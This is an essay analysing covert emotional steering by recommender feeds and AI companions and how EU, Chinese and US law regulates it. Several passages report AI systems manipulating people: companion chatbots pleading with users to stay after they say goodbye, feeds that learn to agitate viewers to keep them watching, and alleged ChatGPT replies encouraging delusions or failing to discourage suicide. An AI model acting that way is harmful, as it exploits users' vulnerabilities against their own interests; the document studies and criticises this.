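For consent to be meaningful, people would need to know what the app infers about their mood and from which signals, what it changes in response, and whether it also gains from keeping them on it longer. They would also need to be able to refuse without losing the rest of the service. Accepting general terms of service would not be enough. Ashton and Franklin's point about how people want to change also applies here, because someone may welcome gentler clips after a bad day but object to an app that makes a bad job easier to tolerate.

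An app should ask for consent when the person is calm, and ask again from time to time, because someone who is miserable at one in the morning may agree to anything that promises relief. The wording should also be neutral. A screen that offers "Feel better" in large letters and "No thanks, I'd rather be sad" in small ones manipulates people into accepting the safeguard.

Users can consent in advance, without a notice every time the app acts. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, though they weren't told which ranking they would get. An app could similarly ask for permission to choose gentler clips on bad evenings, and keep a record that users could check at any time.

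A company that believed notices would stop its interventions from working could test this on people who had already agreed to them. It would notify a random half each time the app intervened and let the other half check the record if they wished. If both groups felt better by the same amount, there would be no reason to omit the notices. If only the group without notices felt better, the company could show people that result and let them decide whether to be notified.

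## What the law forbids and how it is enforced

Companies can ignore the safeguards described so far unless a law requires them. The European Union bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, and separately requires large platforms to look for and reduce risks to their users. China explicitly bans emotional manipulation, but only in services that simulate a person. California and New York mostly require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond properly when users talk about suicide.

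### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the Union. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets them. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines divide each ban into conditions, and that a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them. The table applies the conditions of Article 5(1)(a), the general ban on manipulation, to the late-night feed.

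| Element | What a regulator must show | The late-night feed |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, since the viewer sees the clips but not why they appear |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect is to change substantially what people do | Plausible if the viewer stays up hours later than planned |
| Impaired decision | People become appreciably less able to decide in an informed way, and make a choice they would not otherwise have made | Plausible if continuing to watch counts as a choice |
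| Significant harm | The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful for one tense night or a slightly gloomier month |

Changing someone's mood can count as a technique. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people anxious, which influences their behaviour enough to cause significant harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban applies only when a company intends the harm. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines say the provider or the organisation using the system must have intended it for the ban to apply, at least when the technique is purposefully manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

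FPF's reading fits the Act better. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban as covering systems that have the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and an explanatory passage in the Act adds that significant harm need not be intended. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise dangerously hard, which would be illegal even if its provider never wanted this. But a company could still use the word "purposefully" to argue that the ban doesn't cover a feed that learned by itself to alarm people.

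Significant harm is the hardest element to establish when a system shifts someone's mood slowly. Under its guidelines, the Commission would allow a music service to infer listeners' moods and play songs to match, provided it didn't play too many depressing ones. It would also allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, the secret wellbeing feature would probably be legal, even though it never asks for consent.

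A week of seeing more hostile posts on X made people about 5 points angrier on a 100-point scale, and few would call that significant harm to an individual. But the Act also covers harm to groups, and the Commission counts scale and cumulative effects among the relevant factors. A regulator could therefore argue that a small effect on hundreds of millions of people adds up to significant harm. It would still have to show that the feed caused the effect, and logs alone wouldn't be enough to show that.

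Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof of an impaired decision. Long-term depression could count as a disability. In the Commission's view, loneliness alone does not qualify because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it could still breach the general ban. A viewer who is only tired and tense late at night has no special protection either.

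### Emotion recognition

The AI Act has separate rules for software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or heartbeat. Since February 2025 it has banned such software in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use these systems have had to tell the people exposed to them.

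These rules cover voice software that measures a speaker's tone, but not a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words, because the content of a message is not biometric data. They probably do not cover an ordinary feed either, since it never labels anyone's mood and it would be hard to show that its purpose is to infer emotions.

### What large platforms must do

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms whether or not they use AI. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes several of the duties below.

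| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Not to deceive or manipulate users through the design of the interface |
| 27 | Online platforms | To explain the main factors behind recommendations, and any options for changing them |
| 28 | Platforms that minors can use | To give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security |
| 34 and 35 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | To assess systemic risks every year and take effective measures against them |
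| 38 | The same large platforms and search engines | To offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

The ban on manipulative interfaces excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The ban also concerns how a platform designs and operates its interface, so it applies more clearly to a misleading button than to a badly timed series of alarming clips.

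The transparency duty does little for a viewer in the middle of a session. A platform can truthfully disclose in its terms of service that watch time affects recommendations without telling viewers that tonight's feed has become alarming. The option of a feed without profiling is more useful because it stops the adaptation, but people have to know about it and choose it. After switching, they still follow the accounts that the algorithm led them to.

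The DSA's risk duties suit emotional steering better. The systemic risks they cover include actual or foreseeable serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The DSA's articles don't mention addictive design, but Recital 83, one of its explanatory passages, recognises that interface design may stimulate behavioural addictions, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points out. The Commission can prove a breach by showing that a company assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, without having to trace one person's distress to one feed.

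### The cases against TikTok and Meta

On 6 February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission based its findings partly on TikTok's internal data, which outside researchers can rarely obtain.

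The Commission considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. The press release doesn't name the legal articles at issue, but Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) links the case to the risk duties and the protection of minors.

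The Commission reached similar preliminary findings against Meta's Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that this time the Commission asked for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default, and for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. It also rejected the argument that existing tools were enough. Teenagers can dismiss the time limits that Meta turns on for them, and parental controls depend on parents having the time and skill to use them. Meta has the right to examine the Commission's file and reply in writing.

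A later set of findings against TikTok, on 6 November, comes closest to emotional steering. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the For You feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image among the subjects for which this can be harmful. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems but not analysed them properly.

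The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It said it already gives users direct control over what they see.

The demand about viewing time would change the objective itself, so agitating the user would no longer raise the two-post feed's score. But the benefit depends on what replaces viewing time, because agitation could increase return visits just as well.

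All of these findings are preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover companies too small for the DSA's risk duties. It would ban all traders from using online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also prohibit ten specific practices outright, including repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision, which might cover a companion app that keeps urging users to stay after they say goodbye.

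Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore object to a feed that keeps people watching even if they buy nothing.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. According to a Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate a human relationship to prolong interaction. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent Commission proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

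Article 17 would mostly require companies to provide an off switch for the features it covers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected that partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. The criticism seems right for covert steering in particular, since people who don't know that a feed is affecting their mood have no reason to look for the switch.

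The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Existing consumer law refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new wording adds a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Recent bereavement would probably qualify. It is less clear whether ordinary loneliness or exhaustion would, though Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that these also change how people respond to commercial pressure.

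The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed article on advertising omits this ban. The proposed provision covers only profiling of minors and the use of sensitive categories of data, such as health. It might therefore not cover an advertiser who has merely learned that a customer gives in to advertising late in the evening.

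The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force, so they probably won't bind anyone before 2028.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, according to the full Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They don't cover customer service, work assistance, education or scientific research.

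Two of the bans come closer to covert emotional steering than anything in the AI Act. According to the newspaper report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), providers may not use emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions, in ways that harm their lawful rights and interests. They also may not pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage real relationships. As 郭 describes them, neither ban requires the influence to be hidden or the harm to be significant.

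During a conversation, providers must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and, after more than two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been there. If someone shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a service must also stop as soon as the user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That would prohibit many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in American companion apps.

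Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that platforms must also detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis. This could save lives, but it requires companies to monitor users' moods, and companies could use the same signals to keep users talking. The software will also make mistakes, because even people often misread emotions in text.

The measures probably don't cover a chatbot that exploits someone's fears about retirement to sell a pension, because it would count as customer service. They also don't cover a video feed, because it doesn't imitate a person. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the measures should define their terms more clearly, distinguish direct from indirect providers, and consider people's mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

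The major AI platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao responded quickly, and went well beyond adding reminders. They announced that they were suspending agent features, including customised romantic companions, recreations of dead relatives and chatbots based on particular characters. The suspensions remove a source of emotional steering, but they may also have cut some people off from a companion they valued, and I know of no study of how those people fared.

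### State laws and lawsuits in the United States

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators also need a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

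An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging users to use them more. Legislators removed this provision, which was the most relevant to emotional steering. The enacted law doesn't prohibit a companion chatbot from sending messages that plead with an adult user to stay.

New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires companion services to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. The services must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Both states regulate disclosure that the companion is not human and its response to a crisis more closely than its influence on ordinary decisions.

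辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these laws with the draft of China's measures. In 辛's account, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool, let people decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene only to prevent extreme harm. Chinese regulators assume that users are vulnerable and try to build social values into the product. The contrast is useful, but California's reminders for minors also address ordinary overuse to some extent.

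Courts can also penalise harmful design under older laws. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, according to Negreiro and Anaç. TikTok had settled before the trial. The sum is tiny for companies of this size, but other plaintiffs may now bring similar claims.

The state lawsuits against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.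 The states could use transcripts to show what ChatGPT wrote, but proving that it caused a particular delusion or death would be much harder.

### The regimes compared

| Law | Systems covered | Does intent or covertness matter? | Harm threshold | Who must prove what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | AI systems in the EU | A harmful effect can be enough; only subliminal techniques must be hidden | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The regulator must prove every element | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
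| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | No | Foreseeable risk of serious effects on well-being | The platform must assess its risks; the Commission must show that it did so badly or did too little | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Traders dealing with consumers | Not for the banned tricks | None for the banned tricks | The regulator must show a breach | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover in EU-wide cases |
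| China's interim measures | Human-like services with continuing emotional interaction | Neither appears in the two main bans | Damage to relationships, or to the user's rights and interests | The provider must carry out safety assessments; regulators inspect | Liability for the provider |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | The AI notice depends on whether people would be misled | An injury, if a user sues | The user must show a breach and an injury | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
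| New York's companion law | AI companions | No | None | The attorney general must show a breach | Up to $15,000 a day |

### The objection that the rules are vague

Slaughter and May question whether the Commission can force a platform to redesign itself when the DSA neither defines nor prohibits addictive design. They warn that the changes could hurt content creators and advertisers first, and note that small businesses rely on Facebook and Instagram to find customers.

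The DSA's list of possible measures already includes changing a service's design and its recommender, so large platforms had fair warning that the Commission might ask for such changes. They had much less warning of how much late-night use is too much. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the metrics it relies on and the levels that concern it.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that such design features cause addiction, and that books and television could also count as addictive if the test is "excessive" use.

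ITIF has a reasonable objection to the word "addiction", since researchers disagree about whether heavy use of these systems qualifies. But a law can address a harm without classing it as an addiction. Regulators could ask whether people regularly stay much longer than they intended or lose sleep, and test whether turning off a feature changes this. The comparison with books also leaves out adaptation. A novel may keep someone up late, but its next chapter doesn't change based on how long they spent on the last one.

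More precise rules may miss some steering. If the law lists banned tricks, companies know exactly what to avoid, but a chatbot can influence people without them, as Akbulut and colleagues' experiments suggest. A rule based on effects would cover more steering, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they were complying.

### The objection from free expression

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts under its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. But the court expressly left open whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. The case for protecting a feed that shows alarming clips because someone paused on the last one may therefore be weaker than for one that reflects an editor's judgement.

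Courts have also not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the developer of Character.ai, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected.

Laws threaten expression most when they judge content by the emotions it arouses, because accurate reports of a war or a flood should alarm people. China's measures ban emotional manipulation in the same list as content that incites subversion of state power or harms the nation's honour, and they prohibit content for minors that might provoke extreme emotions. A government could use rules like these against criticism as well as against manipulative AI companions.

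European regulators have mostly targeted features and ranking, which reduces this danger without removing it. The November findings against TikTok specifically cite videos about sadness and isolation, but a recently widowed person may want to watch many videos about grief. A rule against ranking by viewing time would still let that person ask for them, and it would apply equally to videos about grief, burglary and football.
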